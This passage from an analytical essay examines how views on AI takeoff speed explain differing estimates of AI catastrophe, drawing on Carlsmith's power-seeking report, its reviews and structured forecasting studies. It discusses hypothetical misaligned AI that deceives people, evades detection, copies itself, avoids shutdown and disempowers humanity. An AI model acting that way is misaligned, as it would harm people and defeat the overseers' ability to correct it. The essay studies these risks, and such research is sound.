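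Shah's uncertainty widens the range further. If his F were 95 per cent, takeoff would explain 53 per cent of the gap between him and the pessimist whose S is 80, and 83 per cent of the gap between him and the one whose S is 30. The full range is then 40 to 83 per cent, although neither person's expectations about takeoff change.

Pessimists rarely publish S, and they have little reason to work it out. A forecaster who gives gradual takeoff a probability of 10 per cent can raise her S from 30 to 80 per cent and add only 5 points to her total. Shah also had little reason to be careful about F, because changing it by 10 points changes his total by only half a point. People tend to give vague estimates for the kind of takeoff they don't expect, and takeoff's share depends on those estimates.

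Research priorities may have the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that people doing technical safety work may reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because early work matters most in that case. Someone who follows this advice spends her career thinking about fast takeoffs. They also say that it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, because the strategy may affect how likely a fast takeoff is.

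### Other conditional estimates

The next closest thing to Shah's pair of estimates is in a comment on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy. The post is by people who didn't work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument. The commenter describes two worlds. In the first, where the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, the chance of survival is 0 per cent if AI companies accelerate and 1 per cent if they don't. In the second, alignment is merely "tricky" and progress depends a lot on overhangs, which are stocks of unused hardware or money that could suddenly push capabilities forward. Acceleration in that world might raise the chance of survival from 5 to 50 per cent.

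The commenter puts the risk at 99 per cent or more for a fast takeoff with hard alignment, and at 50 to 95 per cent for a gradual takeoff with tricky alignment. Because the two cases differ in both takeoff speed and how hard alignment is, comparing them can't show which difference matters. That would also require estimates for a fast takeoff with tricky alignment and a gradual one with hard alignment, which the commenter doesn't give.

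The comparison within the second world is more useful. According to the post, companies that move quickly now use up the overhang, which makes a later jump less likely. If that is also the commenter's reason, smoothing the takeoff removes 45 points of risk where alignment is tricky. Where alignment is hard, changing the companies' pace removes at most one point. On these guesses, a gradual takeoff greatly reduces risk only if people can solve alignment in the time it gives them.

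In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a related estimate, a 20-point difference in P(doom) between a really good alignment team with lots of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team that its company rushes and treats as an afterthought. Time is only one of the differences between those teams. On the other hand, his figure covers only what happens inside a company, not what governments or the public might do with more time. If 20 points were his full F − S, moving f from 5 to 90 per cent would add 17 points to his estimate, compared with about 54 for Shah.

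Other people condition their estimates on when superintelligence arrives instead. In one forum exchange, a participant put the chance of extinction at 80 per cent if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, but could see a good argument for less than 25 per cent if it is thirty years away. We can't infer from this how much the risk depends on takeoff speed, because AI that arrives in 2056 could still go from human level to far beyond it in a week.

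Structured forecasting has produced many conditional questions, but those about AI risk mostly concern events other than takeoff. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions). The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. The researchers then estimated how much information each question would give about whether AI will cause human extinction.

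A question is informative in this sense if its answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot and she doesn't already know what the answer will be. On Shah's numbers, there is a 5 per cent chance he would learn that takeoff was fast, which would raise his estimate by 60 points, and a 95 per cent chance he would learn that it was gradual, which would lower it by about 3 points. The average change is about 6 points. That is large for someone who starts at 10 per cent, but much smaller than the 60 points that make takeoff look so decisive in the interview.

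The prediction market Manifold has used some of the study's questions. One asks for separate forecasts for whether or not revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years between 2023 and 2030. This condition mixes takeoff speed with how soon powerful AI arrives. Fast revenue growth suggests that powerful AI is coming soon, which should raise the risk before any fixed date. It is also what gradualists expect to see before AI becomes dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky's main scenario has ordinary economic growth up to the end. A trader could therefore reasonably give a higher risk in the high-revenue case while believing that gradual takeoff is safer.

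It would be more useful to ask for two probabilities of catastrophe by a fixed date, one if takeoff is slow by Christiano's output test and one if it isn't. A market would still have trouble pricing extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

### Why a gradual takeoff might be safer

Shah's main argument is that if each AI system is only somewhat more capable than the last, some system will probably cause a disaster that people survive and can learn from before any system can cause extinction. He thinks extinction would almost certainly involve deception, since people would switch off a dangerous system that didn't account for their interference. But he would be very surprised if no earlier system had been caught deceiving anyone, because he expects AI systems, like children, to lie badly before they lie well. He admits that he has no particular argument to rule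 out a system whose first serious deception succeeds.

Forecasters have estimated how likely it is that smaller failures will come first. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, quotes two questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about AI malfunctions before 2032. Forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance to a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does a billion dollars' damage, and 25 per cent to one that kills at least 1,000 or does 200 billion dollars' damage. The post subtracts the second figure from the first to get a 55 per cent chance of a disaster between those sizes. These numbers support the idea that survivable failures are likely, but a software error in a power grid could do a billion dollars' damage without teaching anybody about alignment.

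Alexander's definition is more demanding. By a warning shot he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the arrival of COVID. He thinks it 50 per cent likely that one will come before AI reaches the point where humans can no longer stop it. It would take an AI clever enough to do something horrible in a coordinated way, but not clever enough to wait until nobody could catch it. He also describes how a warning shot might never come. People may be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, so that early errors stay small and companies pass them off as ordinary bugs. Superintelligence might then appear in a laboratory and be patient enough to wait.

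A slow, continuous takeoff would also give people time to act on warnings. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems before the most dangerous ones existed, and governments, which usually regulate after a problem appears, would have a chance to do so. Researchers could also use each generation of AI to help align the next. That works only if the two generations are similar enough for the older one to be useful, so a big jump between them could make this method fail even after years of warning.

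Alexander's hopes similarly depend on whether the least capable AI that can solve the alignment problem arrives before AI that humans can't stop. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the point of no return comes within three years of AGI, and a 50 per cent chance that it comes within ten. A decade would allow time for several rounds of AI-assisted alignment research, but Shah's week might not allow time for even one.

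A gradual takeoff also makes it harder for anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Shah would be surprised if the first human-level AI gave its owner anything close to one. If power shifts a little at a time, he said, no country or company can ever know that it has won, so there is less to gain from racing ahead without regard for safety. Rivals and governments would also have time to notice and stop a dangerous project.

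Shah's other reasons for optimism also seem to depend on gradual takeoff. He expects AI to become easier to understand as it becomes more capable, because it will use concepts that people also use, such as causation and deception. Researchers might then find the part of a system that represents deception and watch what it does. In a takeoff that lasts a week, nobody would have time to do this, which may be why his estimate rises so steeply for a takeoff that fast.

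### Why it might not be

A 2020 forum analysis collected reasons to doubt that gradual takeoff is clearly safer, although its author still thought it safer on the whole. For example, if AI transforms the economy before it becomes dangerous, there may be mass unemployment and political unrest by then, and policies designed now may no longer fit. Societies may also depend on AI too heavily to stop using it. People who warned of a disaster also lose credibility with each year that AI improves without one.

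The analysis also compares AI with two cases in which scientists checked in advance whether their work could cause a global catastrophe. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, commissioned a similar review of its particle collider. Both projects had an obvious moment to stop and check, but a gradual takeoff has none, so researchers may take each small step without asking where the steps lead. Small risks can also add up. Fifty steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of nearly 40 per cent, which is worse than a single leap with a risk of 30 per cent.

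A gradual takeoff probably also means that more groups have powerful AI, and any of them might make the fatal mistake. A group that built a well-behaved AI might still ruin it by tinkering, and that AI would not necessarily stop another group from building a dangerous one.

The most direct objection to Shah's estimate is that people may see the failures and fix them badly. In an online discussion of his views, a critic argued that AI researchers habitually try one thing after another until something seems to work. The critic cited the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, whose software raised so many false alarms that engineers had delayed its emergency braking by a second. The critic also doubted that an AI accident as frightening as Chernobyl would come early enough to help. An AI that could cause such an accident might be only slightly less capable than one that could end civilisation,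 so the civilisation-ending disaster could easily happen first.

Shah granted that the Uber case was evidence against him. But he thought researchers use crude fixes mostly where failure does little harm, and would behave differently if everybody knew a system might kill them. He rejected a comparison with oil companies and climate change, because the head of an oil company can expect to escape the worst of the damage, while the head of an AI company would die with everyone else. He expected that after a strong enough warning, developers would not build AGI until they had made it safe. In the same discussion, he said conversations with governance researchers had recently made him less optimistic about races between developers, though he remained broadly optimistic.

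That dispute is about whether people will use the extra time well, but they might use it well and still not have enough. If takeoff lasts ten years and alignment takes eleven, a gradual takeoff ends as badly as a sudden one, unless people can slow it down. The invented pessimist could accept everything Shah says about small early failures and honest efforts to fix them, and still put her S at 80 per cent because she thinks the problem is too hard to solve in time.

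## Estimates broken into premises

Another way to find where two people disagree is to split the argument for catastrophe into steps and have both give a probability for each. Carlsmith split his own estimate this way in 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. A dozen reviewers and a panel of superforecasters then gave probabilities for the same steps. None of them had to say how fast takeoff would be, but speed affects some steps much more than others, so their answers indirectly measure how much speed matters.

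### Six premises

The argument is about AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. These systems also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

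| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
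| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit all six premises. He tried low and high values for each premise, which gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent. He says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

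Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40 per cent, even though he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would behave well in every possible situation. He argues that a system needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, and that companies have reasons not to deploy one that looks dangerous. Someone could therefore think alignment is very hard in the abstract and still give this premise a low probability.

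In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new numbers for the premises, so the source of the increase is unclear. Doubling the probability of either the alignment premise or the disempowerment premise would double the total. He had told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people may well be losing control altogether.

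### Where takeoff enters

Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a fast takeoff, but speed matters to his discussion of correction, which means noticing that AI systems are misaligned and fixing or stopping them before the harm is permanent. He says correction is harder when capabilities rise quickly because people have less time to learn from failures, society is in greater upheaval, and a lead of a given number of months is worth more. For example, a developer three months ahead of its rivals would have systems about 19 per cent more capable than theirs if capability doubled every year, but eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

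Two of the six premises depend on whether people correct failures. Carlsmith's first reason for doubting that high-impact failures will happen is that smaller failures should come earlier and people may respond to them. In explaining his 40 per cent estimate for disempowerment, he says that a trillion dollars of damage need not grow into a total loss of control, especially if takeoff is slower. Takeoff speed should therefore mainly affect these two estimates.

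He thinks slow progress does not guarantee correction. Penalties for lying may only teach a system to avoid detectable lies, which is similar to Greenblatt's fear about cheating. Warning shots could also become rarer as systems get better at avoiding detection. People can also ignore a warning for a very long time. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about global warming in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote.

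### The reviews

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the report. The reviewers included Soares of MIRI, Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and the philosopher David Thorstad, who wanted a better argument that planning systems would seek power at all. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described himself as less steeped in the AI debate than others. He gave one of the lowest estimates, though a few years later he forecast an intelligence explosion.

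The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians from May 2023, after the forecasters had discussed their answers as a group and others had joined them.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
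|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
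| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's total is nearly four million times Thorstad's. But the table exaggerates the usual disagreement because it omits most of the reviewers whose totals were in the middle. The median of the twelve published totals is just under 3 per cent, close to Carlsmith's.

Kokotajlo's total is more than twice Lifland's, although they gave identical numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Kokotajlo expected powerful AI somewhat sooner and thought a trillion-dollar failure was more likely to grow into a complete loss of control. He also set his total well above the product of his probabilities for the premises. Lifland's 30 per cent covers only catastrophes that fit Carlsmith's argument, and he gave 35 to 40 per cent for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

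### Does a high estimate need a fast takeoff?

Aschenbrenner thought AI could take over only after a fast takeoff ("foom") or a very long deception, in which many different systems all seemed harmless for years while people handed them more and more control. He expected dangerous AI to arrive in a world already full of other capable AI systems, whose owners would use them to stop it. Rival nations and companies already hold each other in check, and he saw no reason why AI systems would be different. Governments could also cut off a rogue system's supply of computing hardware, with warships or missiles if they had to. A long deception seemed implausible to him because, for example, the American and Chinese military systems would have to fail in the same way at the same time.

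His review therefore implies that the risk is far higher under a fast takeoff than under a gradual one. He wrote that if somebody in a garage could suddenly build such a system in a world like today's, "we are doomed". That suggests a risk close to 100 per cent in the sudden case, compared with his total estimate of half a per cent. Shah's pair of estimates shows a similar pattern.

Carlsmith replied in the same document that his main worry requires neither foom nor coordinated deception. He imagined a world of many powerful AI systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. The systems might compete and hold each other in check indefinitely, but people would still lose power if they could no longer compete with any of them. The systems could all be misaligned without planning anything together, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone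 who builds one will build a misaligned one.

If Carlsmith's click-seeking world is realistic, a gradual takeoff can support a high estimate. Aschenbrenner's case against it relies on the tools people would have, including specialised AI for cyber defence. Carlsmith considers these tools a temporary fix at best. He thinks that as misaligned systems improve, people will need equally capable aligned systems, because other ways of controlling the misaligned ones will eventually stop working. Their different estimates of disempowerment therefore partly reflect a disagreement about alignment.

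Soares came to his high estimate by a different argument. He thought catastrophe only required alignment to be too hard to finish between when the first team has a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one, though he did not expect it to be the hardest technical problem people have faced. He also expected people to use that period badly. He compared the idea that alignment might be easy enough to do at the last minute to hoping that code will have no bugs.

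He also doubted that warning shots would help. He called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risk, and predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, even though it has few defenders and dubious benefits. AI, by contrast, has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but expected a stronger response to a truly terrible AI disaster. He thought that if a rogue system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, countries might ban research and threaten to bomb each other's largest computing centres.

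Soares's pessimism about institutions would apply at any speed, but his estimate still depends partly on how fast takeoff is. Like Shah's critic, he thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, partly because he expected capabilities to rise quickly. He argued that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that a million hours by fourteen-year-olds would accomplish, and that AI might go from one level to the other in a weekend. Carlsmith asked Soares how his estimate would change if takeoff were slower or a decisive strategic advantage were harder to get, and suspected that much of their disagreement was about these two points.

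### Dividing the gap by premise

Because each total is a product, the ratio between two people's totals is the product of the ratios between their premises. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to about 44 per cent, which is 8.5 times Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent. From the first premise to the last, the ratios are 1.18, 1.13, 1.88, 1.38, 2.38 and 1.03. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each premise has a definite share of the gap:

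**share of a premise = log(ratio for that premise) ÷ log(ratio of the two products)**

For alignment difficulty, that is log 1.88 divided by log 8.5, or 29 per cent. Unlike the formula used earlier for two people's takeoff estimates, this one divides up a ratio instead of a difference in percentage points, and the order of the premises does not affect the result.

The next table applies the method to Kokotajlo and five others. Kokotajlo is the most pessimistic reviewer who worked through all six premises with care (Soares wrote his six numbers down quickly). "Correction" combines high-impact failures and disempowerment. We calculated the shares from the published premises, and they do not appear in Carlsmith's report or the reviews.

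| Kokotajlo compared with | Ratio of products | Alignment difficulty | Correction | Timelines | Incentives and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 8.5 | 29% | 56% | 8% | 7% |
| Aschenbrenner | 84 | 14% | 43% | 25% | 18% |
| Garfinkel | 108 | 34% | 37% | 20% | 8% |
| Superforecasters | 209 | 5% | 79% | −1% | 17% |
| Thorstad | 2 million | 46% | 44% | 0% | 10% |

Correction has the largest share in every row except Thorstad's, where it is almost level with alignment. The two are also close in Garfinkel's row, because he thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that do not seek power. The timelines share reflects the 2070 deadline rather than takeoff or alignment. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both thought that the AI systems in question would probably not exist by then. With timelines left out, correction accounts for 57 per cent of the gap between Kokotajlo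 and Aschenbrenner, and alignment for 19 per cent. For Garfinkel, the figures are 47 and 43 per cent.

The superforecasters' numbers are the clearest evidence that a low estimate need not come from optimism about alignment. They gave the alignment premise 58 per cent, 18 points more than Carlsmith did, and also thought powerful AI was more likely to exist by 2070. Their total is lower because they expected people to prevent most serious failures and contain nearly all the rest, with only a 5 per cent chance of disempowerment after a trillion dollars of damage.

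Carlsmith revised his views only slightly in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions that take decades to resolve. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. He was particularly reluctant to defer to the forecasters on the last premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, because it is largely a question of ethics. He put that premise at 95 per cent, while their median was 40.

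A fast takeoff would change some people's estimates much more than others', which shares of a ratio don't show. If takeoff were so fast that correction always failed, both correction premises would be 100 per cent. With each person's other numbers unchanged, the superforecasters' product would rise from 0.2 to 17 per cent, and Carlsmith's from 5 to 20. Kokotajlo's would rise only from 44 to 51, because he already expected correction to fail. Aschenbrenner's would rise from 0.5 to 4 per cent, which is eight times as high but still far below Kokotajlo's. Assuming that correction always fails would therefore remove much of the disagreement between the superforecasters and Kokotajlo, but much less of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo.

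### What the correction share measures

Takeoff accounts for only part of the correction share. Two people who expect the same takeoff can give very different estimates of disempowerment because they have different opinions of governments and companies. Aschenbrenner and Soares, for example, both drew lessons from the pandemic that had nothing to do with how fast AI will improve. Soares concluded that civilisation learns nothing from disasters, while Aschenbrenner concluded that it is far too cautious about new technology. He noted that governments suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and that none of them ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although this might have brought vaccines at least six months earlier. He expected the same caution to help shut down AI systems that misbehaved.

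Takeoff can also affect premises outside the correction share. A fast takeoff leaves less time for alignment research, so it could make the third premise more likely. In Aschenbrenner's case it could do the same for the sixth, catastrophe. He gave that premise only 50 per cent, partly because he thought people would stop any AI with really bad goals, so the systems that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. One might maximise economic output and neglect opera. That reason for optimism would disappear if people had no time to stop any AI. Adding his whole catastrophe premise to the correction share would raise that share from 43 to 58 per cent. He acknowledged that his views did not fit the last steps well. His 20 per cent for disempowerment already left out most of the mild cases, so he may have counted some of his optimism twice.

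The correction share could therefore be either too high or too low as a measure of takeoff. These numbers don't show which, because Carlsmith did not ask the reviewers for any probability conditional on takeoff speed. Their estimates show that they disagreed at least as much about what would happen after misaligned systems were deployed as about whether such systems would be tempting to deploy.

Another difficulty is that people's stated totals don't always match the product of the probabilities they give the premises. Kokotajlo's stated total was 65 per cent, 21 points more than his product, and about a sixth of the gap between him and Carlsmith can't be attributed to any premise. Including that unexplained part lowers alignment's share of the gap from 29 to 25 per cent and correction's from 56 to 47. Kokotajlo went above the product partly because he thought people should defer at least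 a little to the pessimists. The superforecasters' stated total of 1 per cent is nearly five times their product. Some of that difference may be a statistical artefact, since multiplying the medians of six separate questions need not give the median forecaster's total.

The superforecasters also gave higher numbers when the question changed. They gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40 per cent, so the two answers imply a chance of about 2.4 per cent from cases where AGI exists by 2070 alone. That is more than ten times the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. The later deadline explains some of the increase.

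### The multiple-stage objection

Kokotajlo and Soares both thought that Carlsmith's method was biased towards low totals. Soares argued that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they tend to choose middling probabilities at every step. If each step gets about 50 per cent, six steps give 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

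Soares tested this on himself. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent. Those multiply to 77 per cent. His quick numbers for the full version's six premises multiply to 69 per cent, eight points lower, and he thought even 77 was too low.

A related mistake is to forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. This matters for takeoff because speed affects more than one premise. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance. She thinks a trillion-dollar failure is 90 per cent likely if takeoff is fast and 20 per cent likely if it is gradual, and she gives the same two numbers for such a failure growing into disempowerment. Averaged over both kinds of takeoff, each step has a probability of 34 per cent, and multiplying the two gives about 12 per cent. But her views imply 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.04,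 or about 19 per cent. The failure is evidence of a fast takeoff, so once it has happened, the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 20 to 53 per cent. Her number for the second step should therefore be 57 per cent.

Carlsmith accepted that the danger was real. In his reply to Soares, he named a fast or concentrated takeoff and general incompetence in civilisation's response as two of the main candidates for a hidden cause that would make several premises true together. But he did not agree that longer arguments are always misleading. Multiplying probabilities is appropriate, for example, when someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. His three-premise version also comes to about 5 per cent (65% × 35% × 20%), like the longer one, but this is weak support because he had grown used to the longer version and tried to keep his numbers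 consistent.

The estimate also depends on whether the premises describe a path to catastrophe or to survival. Soares pointed out that one could instead list what humanity needs in order to survive. If it needed three things, with probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival would be 22.5 per cent. He used these illustrative numbers to show that the same habit of choosing moderate probabilities can produce a 5 per cent chance of doom in one format and 77.5 per cent in another. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether humanity needs all three, and that it would surely have some chance of surviving without one of them. Lifland's complaint was similar to Soares's. He thought that listing steps towards catastrophe draws attention away from how hard it might be to reach lasting safety, particularly when many different groups can build dangerous AI.

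A bias towards middling numbers would also affect the shares. It would pull people's estimates for each premise closer together and so hide some of their disagreement, perhaps more for some premises than for others. The total is still more vulnerable than the shares, because small errors in the same direction compound when six estimates are multiplied. If each of Carlsmith's first five estimates were 10 per cent higher (71.5 per cent instead of 65, for example), his total would rise by 61 per cent, to about 8 per cent.

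### Two other structures

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from four stories of how humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. Doom requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of their probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier stories have failed.

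This format still multiplies probabilities, so middling numbers still have a large effect. A person who gives each story a 50 per cent chance gets a P(doom) of about 6 per cent, and one who gives each story 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent. But the format shows which stories a low estimate relies on. The superforecasters, for instance, would have to put most of their confidence in the fourth, detecting and disabling dangerous systems, which a fast takeoff would threaten most directly. A fast takeoff would also threaten the second, because governments need time to agree on a ban, but it would have little effect on the first. The stories also have no 2070 deadline, so two people who disagree only about when powerful AI will arrive can give the same P(doom). In Carlsmith's format, that disagreement explains a quarter of the gap between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner.

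Neither list includes takeoff as a step. The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), which produced *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, does include it. Its network of linked questions covers the routes to human-level AI, the speed and continuity of progress afterwards, the effects of safety research, and the ways people might lose control. Because the answer to one question changes the probabilities of several others, a forecaster could set takeoff to fast, then to gradual, and compare the resulting risk. The comparison would include takeoff's effects on correction, alignment and the chance of a decisive strategic advantage, which would avoid treating connected steps as if they were separate.

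It would also require far more judgement than Carlsmith's six numbers. If one outcome depends directly on five yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who allows for every combination must give 32 conditional probabilities for that outcome alone, many of them about situations she has never thought about. The project's summary report set out the structure and described software that could take such estimates, but it gave no overall probability of catastrophe of its own.

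## Surveys and structured forecasting

Carlsmith's reviewers answered the same questions, but they wrote separately and nobody asked them to agree on what evidence would settle their differences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice brought AI optimists and pessimists together to debate identically worded questions. Everyone forecast the same outcomes by the same dates, which removed two of the main difficulties in comparing published estimates, but most of the disagreement remained both times.

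### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first attempt ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Institute, counts 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe, a broader category. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent and 2.13 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's forecasts.

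The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. That five-year gap is small compared with the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction, so the speed of AI progress over the next decade probably wasn't their main disagreement. They could still have disagreed about takeoff, because people who expect human-level AI in the same year can expect very different things to happen the year after.

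Some readers thought the tournament had not given the argument for AI risk a fair hearing. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument before, and others complained that discussion dwindled or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. The Institute designed its second study partly to address these criticisms.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

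*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed and what would change their minds. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The "concerned" group were eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

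The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and had a call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could explain the other side's best arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

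Even that slight convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, then a new model. One of the three went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more feasible. Another of the six had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover.

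That last change was possible because the study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith or Ord does. It counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the human population stays below a million, or annual world output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous but powerless would not count. The gap between the groups therefore includes any disagreement about whether AI systems that took control would kill nearly everyone.

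### Scoring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with an answer due by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. Those two figures and the participant's overall estimate determine the risk if the answer is no. For example, suppose a forecaster's overall estimate is 20 per cent, and she thinks a yes is 35 per cent likely and would raise her estimate to 28 per cent. A no must then lower it to 15.7 per cent, so that the weighted average of the two cases is 20 per cent.

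The researchers scored each question in two ways. Its "value of information" is how much the answer should change one person's estimate, on average. Its "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates. Both scores use logarithms, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent may be a bigger change of mind than a rise from 15 to 18 per cent.

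The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that leading models operating outside the laboratory could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers illustrate the question's score using the pair of opponents with the median result among all 121 possible pairs, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

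| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Existential risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Existential risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between the two, because it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake, while a no would narrow it. To average the two cases, the researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a single 22 per cent chance of a yes. On average, the gap should shrink by about one point. The published figure, which uses the logarithmic scale, is a reduction of 5.35 per cent in the disagreement.

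The result is so small partly because a forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Weighted by her own 31.5 per cent chance of a yes, Yael's two conditional estimates average to her original 22.9. If Blake also thought a yes was 31.5 per cent likely, the expected gap in points would not change. It shrinks only because he thinks a yes is less likely than she does, which gives more weight to the answer that would reassure her. A crux can therefore close much of a gap only if two people disagree a lot about how likely it is and the answer matters a great deal to at least one of them. Another pair, Flint and Riley, gave the METR question a 1 per cent and a 55 per cent chance of a yes, and for them it should close 23 per cent of the gap.

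The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to raise their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will ever raise her estimate above 1 per cent.

The researchers also describe a nearly perfect crux. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent, but they agree that it is 90 per cent likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. The first thinks such growth has a 1 per cent chance and the second a 44 per cent chance. Learning whether this growth will happen would remove almost all of their disagreement. If the takeoff assumption explained the whole gap between optimists and pessimists, they would likewise agree on how dangerous each kind of takeoff is and disagree only about which to expect.

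### The questions closest to takeoff

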